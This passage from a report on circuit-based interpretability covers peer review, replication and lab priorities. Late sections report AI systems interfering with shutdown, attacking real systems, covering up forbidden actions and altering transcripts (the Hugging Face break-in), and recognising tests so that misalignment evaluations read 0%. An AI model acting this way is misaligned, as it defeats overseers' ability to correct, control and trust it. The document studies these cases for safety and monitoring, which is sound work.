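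Circuits for different tasks may also overlap because the model uses the same components for both, rather than because the search failed. Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn general operations, such as retrieving a word from the prompt, and reuse them across tasks. Overlap alone is weak evidence for this, since the component circuits they found overlapped even between unrelated tasks. Interventions are more convincing. Merullo and colleagues improved a model's answers about coloured objects by making four heads act as they do in the IOI task.

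Interventions can also test a specific claim without a complete list of edges, such as the claim that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit send the name movers a signal about name order. Without using the model's answers, Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream between these two groups of heads would most strongly shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, which reversed the model's average preference, and made the model favour the wrong name on 45% of prompts.

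The claim about the signal therefore passed a demanding test, although the published IOI circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests. The patch shows that the signal affects the name movers, but it does not show how earlier components produce the signal. Franco and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-2 small may produce it differently for each order of names.

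## Which results have been peer reviewed, and which are preprints or company reports?

Most of the search methods and small-model circuits described above passed peer review, in which outside experts read a paper before a journal, conference or workshop accepts it. Anthropic instead published its studies of Claude on its own website, as it has most of its circuit research since 2021. How much this difference matters depends on what reviewers check and whether anyone has since repeated the work.

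### What each kind of outlet checks

At a journal, an editor sends a manuscript to outside experts, who may ask for changes over several rounds. Few circuit studies go through this process. One that did is *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026), which traced how a small transformer applies invented functions to new inputs. The journal PLOS One received the paper on 2 September 2025, accepted it on 16 December and published it on 4 February 2026. PLOS One also publishes the reviews and the authors' replies.

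A peer-reviewed paper can still contain a weak step. Tang and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of their analysis, saying that earlier work, apparently the IOI study, had shown that these blocks mattered less in such tasks. But in the IOI study, Wang and colleagues found that ablating all the MLP blocks after the first destroyed the behaviour. The omission may be harmless in Tang and colleagues' model, but the IOI study does not justify it.

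Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which referee full papers. The main ones for circuit research are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and COLM. Several anonymous reviewers usually comment on each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims, but they seldom rerun the experiments. Their comments can still improve a paper. For example, ICLR's program chairs asked the IOI researchers to discuss the limitations more critically and to revise a few claims that reviewers considered overstated or poorly supported.

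Workshops are smaller meetings, usually attached to a conference, and their reviews tend to be shorter and more lenient. Many do not count as formal publication, so researchers can present early work there and submit it to a main conference later. Wang and colleagues presented the IOI circuit at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022 before ICLR accepted it for 2023. Peer review strictly covers only the version the referees read, and papers can change between versions. The abstract on Wang and colleagues' ICLR page describes a circuit of 28 heads, while the current version describes 26.

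A preprint is a paper that researchers post on a public server, such as arXiv, without waiting for peer review. Moderators check that it is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but not that its results are correct. Most of the peer-reviewed papers in this field were preprints first.

A company decides what to publish on its own site. Colleagues may review the work carefully first, but readers usually cannot see their objections. On forums such as LessWrong, most of the checking happens after publication, when other users comment. Drori published his criticism of weight-sparse circuits as a forum post, and a commenter suggested a stricter test below it.

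### Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread, which began partly as a substitute for Distill, the online journal for interactive articles that had published *Zoom In*. According to an older version of the site's front page, the researchers would previously have submitted their work to Distill, but it was on hiatus.

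The Transformer Circuits Thread publishes both long studies and much less substantial work. By November 2025, its index listed 47 items besides the original Distill series. Of these, 17 were collections of short "Circuits Updates", and others were labelled as preliminary or informal notes. In the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved way to read concepts from a model's activations. Anthropic asks readers in the introduction to treat such results like those of a colleague speaking "for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper".

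Some of the longer articles include comments from outside researchers. For the 2022 article on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues invited comments from people already studying these heads, and two of them reported replications.

Anthropic used outside comments more extensively in July 2026, when it published responses from three groups alongside *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The paper argues that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report and reason with. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache et al., 2026) collects the responses. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic before publication, and they write that the paper changed partly as a result.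 In their first draft, for example, they objected that Anthropic had not shown whether a concept enters this set all at once or by degrees. Later versions of the paper included an analysis of ambiguous inputs, in which the model's later layers settled abruptly on one interpretation.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He was not convinced of every finer detail and suspected that some would not generalise to other models.

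This process resembles peer review, and Nanda did more than most referees do. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and they could not reject the paper. Nanda was also not a complete outsider, having co-written the 2021 framework and the article on induction heads at Anthropic.

### Where the main results appeared

The table covers 21 works, all but one of which appeared earlier in this report. The exception is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), in which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on open Pythia models. Later papers often cite the conference version as Huben and colleagues because the author order changed. "None known" means no known acceptance by a journal, conference or workshop as of December 2026. The most recent works may still be under review.

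| Result | First appearance | Refereed venue and type | Open weights? | Have others reproduced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer framework, Elhage and colleagues | Company site, December 2021 | None known | No | Yes, for induction heads |
| Induction heads, Olsson and colleagues | Company site, March 2022 | None known | No | The heads, yes; their role in few-shot learning, only partly |
| IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues | Preprint and workshop, 2022 | ICLR 2023, conference | Yes | The main steps, yes; the exact circuit varies |
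| Greater-than, Hanna, Liu and Variengien | Preprint, 2023 | NeurIPS 2023, conference | Yes | Partly |
| ACDC, Conmy and colleagues | Preprint, 2023 | NeurIPS 2023, conference | Yes | Yes, but results depend on the settings |
| SAEs on Pythia, Cunningham and colleagues | Preprint, 2023 | ICLR 2024, conference | Yes | The method, yes |
| SAEs on a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues | Company site, October 2023 | None known | No | The method, yes |
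| SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues | Company site, May 2024 | None known | No | The method, yes; outsiders cannot check the individual features |
| Sparse feature circuits, Marks and colleagues | Preprint, 2024 | ICLR 2025, conference | Yes | Partly; the comparison with neurons did not hold up |
| EAP-IG, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov | Preprint, 2024 | COLM 2024, conference | Yes | Yes |
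| Transcoder circuits, Dunefsky and colleagues | Preprint, 2024 | NeurIPS 2024, conference | Yes | The method, yes |
| Attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues | Company site, March 2025 | None known | No | The method, yes |
| Claude case studies, Lindsey and colleagues | Company site, March 2025 | None known | No | Some, in other models |
| MIB, Mueller and colleagues | Preprint, 2025 | ICML 2025, conference | Yes | Other teams have used the benchmark |
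| *circuit-tracer*, Hanna and colleagues | Open software, 2025 | BlackboxNLP 2025, workshop | Yes | Other teams have used the library |
| RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Preprint, 2025 | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues | Company report, 2025 | None known | Yes | Smaller circuits, mostly; their faithfulness is in dispute |
| Neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues | Preprint | ICML 2026, conference | Yes | Partly |
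| Variance of circuits, Méloux and colleagues | Preprint | ICML 2026, conference | Yes | Others have found similar instability |
| Consistency and specificity, Li and Subramani | Preprint, 2026 | None known | Yes | None known |
| Readable neurons, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire | Company site, November 2026 | None known | Yes | Sparsity, partly; its interpretation is in dispute |

The entries on reproduction mostly cover a paper's main claim, not every number in it. For a method or benchmark, the entry records whether other researchers have used it successfully, which is easier to establish than whether an explanation of a model is correct.

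### Three results with different histories

Induction heads are probably the best-established finding in the table, although no peer-reviewed venue is known to have published the original article. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, one of the invited commentators, reported that these heads appeared reliably in his group's two-layer models without MLP blocks. His group replaced each head's attention scores with a simple rule and compared the result with ablating the head. For the head that attends to the previous token, the rule recovered 99% of the loss that ablation caused. For the induction head itself, a rule that looked for exact earlier matches recovered about 65%, and also matching pairs of tokens added another 10%. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found heads in the open-weight models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that met the definition.

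Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) described "robust evidence" for induction heads but noted that researchers still knew little about how they emerge and why models have several. The broader hypothesis about in-context learning in Olsson and colleagues' article has held up less well. They had rated their own evidence for it as strong in small models without MLP blocks but only medium in large ones, so their ratings were a fairly good guide to which claims to rely on.

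The IOI circuit, by contrast, passed review at a leading conference, but later researchers heavily qualified it. Shi and colleagues found that it failed their three statistical tests, and Miller and colleagues showed how much its faithfulness depended on the ablation. The original paper had reported faithfulness of 87%. One of its authors later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other prompts wherever a proposed explanation implies that the change should not matter. The circuit kept about 50% of the original logit difference when the MLP blocks along its paths worked normally, and about 22% under a stricter version that kept only direct connections between its heads.

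These results do not mean the referees should have rejected the paper. Wang and colleagues said in the abstract that their tests showed gaps in the explanation, and some of the tests that exposed further problems did not exist yet. Other studies found the same main steps in GPT-2 medium and Pythia. The evidence supports the outline of the mechanism better than the specific list of heads and edges.

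The Claude case studies appeared in a company report on a closed model. Other researchers have found the report's two-step Dallas circuit in open models, but no one has reproduced its full account of planned rhymes. Both results used the same method and went through whatever internal review Anthropic did, so the report's publication status cannot explain why one is better supported.

### Does status predict reliability?

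Other works in the table also give little reason to treat peer review as a measure of reliability. Cunningham and colleagues' SAE paper was peer reviewed at ICLR, while Bricken and colleagues published theirs on Anthropic's site in the same period. Researchers adopted the method from both papers, and the later doubts about SAEs apply to both.

Referees also accepted the sparse feature circuits paper by Marks and colleagues, which contained an unfair comparison that made neurons look much worse than they were. Arora and colleagues corrected the comparison using the datasets and code released with the paper.

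RelP is a preprint with no known refereed venue, but it has unusually good independent support. Arora and colleagues say they developed the same method at about the same time and kept the name RelP for simplicity. They confirmed that the method did well on MIB in a paper that passed peer review at ICML.

These 21 works are too small and selective a sample to determine whether refereeing has an effect. They are all famous or recent, and a fair comparison would need many more papers, including ones that conferences rejected. Older works have also had more time to attract replications and criticism. All 11 refereed works in the table involve models with open weights, but only four of the ten others do. If refereed results turned out to be easier to reproduce, open weights could be the reason.

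Conferences do not require open weights, however. ICLR accepted OpenAI's paper on SAEs in 2025, even though the paper's largest SAE was trained on GPT-4, a closed model. Anthropic could therefore submit studies of Claude to conferences without releasing the model.

### The case for referees and the case for speed

The best argument for peer review is that researchers have to answer critics they did not choose. This matters especially when a company studies its own product and decides which results to release. A referee could ask Lindsey and colleagues how they chose their ten case studies, or request a test on poems selected in advance. A conference can make acceptance depend on the answer, whereas Anthropic could ignore the same request in a forum comment.

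Referees mostly enforce a field's existing standards, and in circuit research those standards have been low in some respects. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are, even though the statistical tools for doing so are old and simple. They recommend that every study repeat its circuit search on resampled data and report how much the circuits vary. A paper can currently pass peer review without doing this, but if conferences required it, peer review would become a better guide to whether a circuit is stable.

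Peer review also does not make a study independent. The workshop paper on *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna and colleagues, has four authors, and three of them, including the two senior authors, list Anthropic as their affiliation. Referees could judge whether the library worked as described, but their approval is not an independent test of Anthropic's method.

The case for publishing quickly is that the methods change quickly. Marks and colleagues presented sparse feature circuits at ICLR in April 2025, about a year after releasing their preprint. By then, Anthropic had published circuit tracing, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of sparse feature circuits. Several groups had built their own versions of circuit tracing by August 2025, less than five months after it appeared.

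In July 2026, a paper by Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading concepts from activations. Researchers soon proposed an improvement in a forum post. By October, when a paper submitted to a journal in July might not yet have received its first reviews, Ayonrinde and Lindsey had combined this improvement with their own changes and released their code and an online demonstration on an open Qwen model.

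Anthropic's articles are also very long and let readers explore features and graphs interactively, neither of which is possible in a conference paper of about ten pages. Anthropic can also use its site to publish useful work that referees might reject, including a 2025 note on how transcoders can misrepresent a model's mechanism. Authors can add corrections too, as Chris Olah did for the 2021 framework after the team discovered that a software bug had affected a diagram. The corrected version showed more interaction between attention heads than the original.

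But a paper can be released quickly and still be refereed. Most of the refereed works in the table appeared first as preprints, so other researchers could use them immediately. Anthropic could also submit shorter versions of its main studies for review. The extra work might delay other research, but speed is not a good reason to avoid refereeing altogether, particularly for claims that people outside the field are likely to repeat.

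### Review is not replication

Referees assess whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusions, while replication tests whether repeating the work produces the same evidence.

The simplest check is to rerun the same experiment on the same model. Anyone can do this for the IOI circuit, because OpenAI released GPT-2 small. But a successful rerun would show only that Wang and colleagues reported their measurements correctly. The 87% figure could be reproducible and still be a poor measure of the circuit's quality, since other reasonable procedures give very different numbers.

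A second form of test keeps the model but changes the data or the procedure. Researchers used it to learn that the IOI circuit's edges vary, and it is a better test of whether an explanation depends on arbitrary choices. Mueller and colleagues try to make such tests routine with MIB, which remains open to new entries. They included two tasks that circuit researchers had not studied much, because methods developed on the same few tasks may work well only on those tasks. This kind of benchmark can expose a weak search method long after a conference has accepted the paper describing it, but it does not check claims about what individual heads do.

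The third form uses another model, which tests whether a finding is general but makes a failure harder to interpret. For example, attempts to reproduce planned rhymes in smaller models failed, which could mean that Anthropic misinterpreted Haiku or that the smaller models work differently. Differences in method add to the uncertainty. When Goodfire traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, it trained its transcoder on 100 million tokens, few by current standards, and used ReLU where Anthropic had used JumpReLU. Those choices could explain some of the oddly narrow features it found.

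Outsiders can replicate the Claude case studies only in this third way, because Haiku's weights are not public. Peer review would not fill that gap, because referees would not have the model either. Anthropic could fill much of the gap without releasing the weights if it let outside researchers choose the prompts and interventions in advance and published every result.

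## Has circuit analysis proved useful, and do laboratories still pursue it?

Circuit analysis has worked in some small practical demonstrations, but no public case from 2026 clearly shows that a circuit changed a decision about how to train or release a model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose researchers did much of the work described above, no longer treat a full account of a model's mechanisms as their main goal. The most informative tests of usefulness compare circuits, or the features that make them up, with simpler methods for the same task.

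### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues included a practical test in their paper on sparse feature circuits. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender.

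They corrected this with a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming):

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's output. There were 67.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the person's profession. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, including features for words associated with women.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
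4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still ablated.

The table shows how often the answers matched each person's profession and gender on balanced test data, where a classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% |
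| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% |

SHIFT did as well as training on balanced data, without any biographies of female professors or male nurses. That would be valuable when no available data separates the right cue from the wrong one.

The test conditions favoured SHIFT, though. The model was tiny, and the researchers had planted a cue that anyone reading the feature descriptions would recognise. SHIFT also uses the list of features but not the connections between them, so its success is stronger evidence for the usefulness of readable features than for that of circuits.

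### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If researchers know which part of a model stores a fact, it seems natural to edit that part when the fact is wrong or outdated. Meng, Bau and colleagues tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject of a sentence with random noise, then restores individual activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. For sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the MLP blocks in the middle layers had the largest effect. They then rewrote the weights of one of these blocks so that the model placed the tower in Rome.

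In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to particular layers helps show where to edit it. They traced many facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several different layers, and found that an edit's success was essentially unrelated to the size of the tracing effect at that layer. The choice of layer predicted success well, and adding the tracing effect for that fact barely improved the prediction.

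They then changed the editing task to bring it closer to what tracing measures. In the version with the strongest relationship, the edit had to make the model give the right answer even when noise corrupted the subject. Tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation in success.

This result is less surprising given that every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact that the model retrieves in another. Causal tracing also relies on random noise, which Zhang and Nanda later found can greatly exaggerate the role of MLP blocks. The result undermines the use of successful edits as evidence that researchers found where a fact is stored, though it doesn't show that facts have no location.

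A more detailed account of the mechanism may be a better guide to where to edit a model than a tracing score. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues distinguished the MLP blocks that look up a fact from the components that later carry it to the output. When they edited the lookup blocks, the models were less likely to reveal the old fact under a different question format, and the fact was harder to restore by further training. Knowing the mechanism may help when the aim, as here, is to remove a fact thoroughly rather than to change one answer.

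### SAE features against simpler probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested SAEs on a task that companies care about, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Their report, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, compares an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the residual stream, with a probe that can use only a few SAE features. The researchers had expected the SAE probe to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, such as new jailbreaks, because readable features should capture the concept itself rather than accidental patterns in the training data.

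Instead, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe limited to one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded some of the relevant information.

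One positive result was that the SAE probes helped the team notice accidental patterns in its own dataset, which it then removed. The features in SHIFT were likewise useful because a person could read them and spot something wrong. A linear probe needs examples of what it should detect, so comparisons of this kind favour linear probes whenever researchers already know what they are looking for.

The team nevertheless made basic SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supported that decision. It compared SAE probes with standard probes on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for SAEs.

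### Attempts on commercial models

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a repair of a commercial model guided by circuit work. It examines questions on which Claude 3.5 Haiku's training to avoid harm interfered with choosing the correct option, and traces the errors to a refusal feature. Pushing the model's activations away from that feature's direction (steering) raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%.

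This is good evidence that the refusal feature caused the errors. It is less clear that suppressing refusal is a good fix, since it might also make the model comply with requests it should decline. Anthropic published the work as an informal note in November 2025 and did not report changing a model because of it.

In 2026, the best-documented use of interpretability before a release involved a different technique, natural language autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers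 confirmed such findings by independent methods.

A description of this kind identifies the information in an activation but does not trace how the model computed it or how later layers use it, so it isn't a circuit. The researchers also do not report that the findings changed the decision to release the model.

### Google DeepMind's "pragmatic" turn

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up what it called the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and judge their progress by measurable tasks.

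In their main example, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. This made the tests informative again, although the researchers had not explained how the model recognised them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change of research direction, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

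The team's experience with SAEs was another reason. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, measuring success by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. Nanda and colleagues write that this taught them little about whether SAEs could make models understandable, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable. They learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where it was clear when a method failed.

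They also argue that interpretability's practical successes so far have come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. They do not rule out that it could work with more time, or ask others to stop trying.

The team starts with the simplest method that might answer a question. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this in July 2025, when they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with attempts to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and varied the prompt. The interference disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Ambiguous instructions were therefore a likelier explanation than self-preservation.

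Circuit analysis therefore remains a tool for questions that simpler methods cannot answer. Google DeepMind also still provides outside researchers with materials they can use for circuit tracing. In the month of the announcement, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its open Gemma 3 models.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. For most of its history, the team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

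One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's computation doesn't appear in its text, monitors will need to examine its activations.

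The other main reason is the growing number of real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and Anthropic's team has recently spent much of its time on such cases. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

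The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how little investigators may have to work with. The independent evaluator METR relied on about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had altered. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. Better circuit methods would not have helped without access to the model. Even with access, researchers would have had to explain long tasks involving many agents, and an attribution graph explains only a single token.

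Anthropic still does some circuit analysis. Its study of interference weights in a one-layer model, described earlier, appeared in 2026. In May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. Researchers can therefore use circuit analysis to help choose which features to adjust. Circuits could also help the team find the causes of misbehaviour, although it can often investigate these by changing the prompt or reading activations directly.

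### Was full reverse-engineering a mistake?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of work and considerable investment have produced few useful results because the goal itself is misguided. They describe large models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour emerges from a vast number of small interactions. In their view, an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out most of those interactions. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity that are spread over many neurons and correspond to concepts such as honesty. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, known as representation engineering.

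An earlier study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), gives their argument some support. The researchers examined how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They found the heads that pick out the correct answer's letter and partly explained them as tracking an option's place in the list. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the explanation covered only part of what the heads did. The low specificity that Li and Subramani found is also a practical problem, because ablating a circuit to remove one dangerous ability could damage many harmless ones.

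The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fits what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, since it used a direction for a concept and no circuit. But their argument is stronger against a complete explanation of a whole model than against a partial explanation of one behaviour. A partial explanation can be short and still predict something new, as the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model did.

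Nanda and colleagues accept much of the criticism of the old goal but keep the tools. Some of their critics think they have conceded too much. In a comment on the announcement, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that the most important scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have written such a plan. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Ngo's argument supports having some people do basic research without a practical target, but it doesn't establish that they should study circuits. The team allows curiosity-driven research, provided that it is regularly tested against a concrete task.

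Cammarata thinks the original goal is more realistic than it seemed. Goodfire's evidence suggests, but does not settle, that most neurons are readable. If they are, much of the disappointment with SAEs is no reason to be pessimistic about circuits. Cammarata proposes studying the network itself again, with AI agents running far more experiments than people could. He says an improved version of InceptionV1 is the first substantial network he feels he mostly understands, and that he found similar results for neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

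Agents could weaken the objection that circuit analysis takes too much human labour. They would not by themselves answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, because a million accurate neuron descriptions could still be too much for anyone to understand. To persuade Nanda's team, Goodfire would also have to show that its neuron descriptions help people find or fix problems in a model better than a probe or a careful reading of the transcript does.
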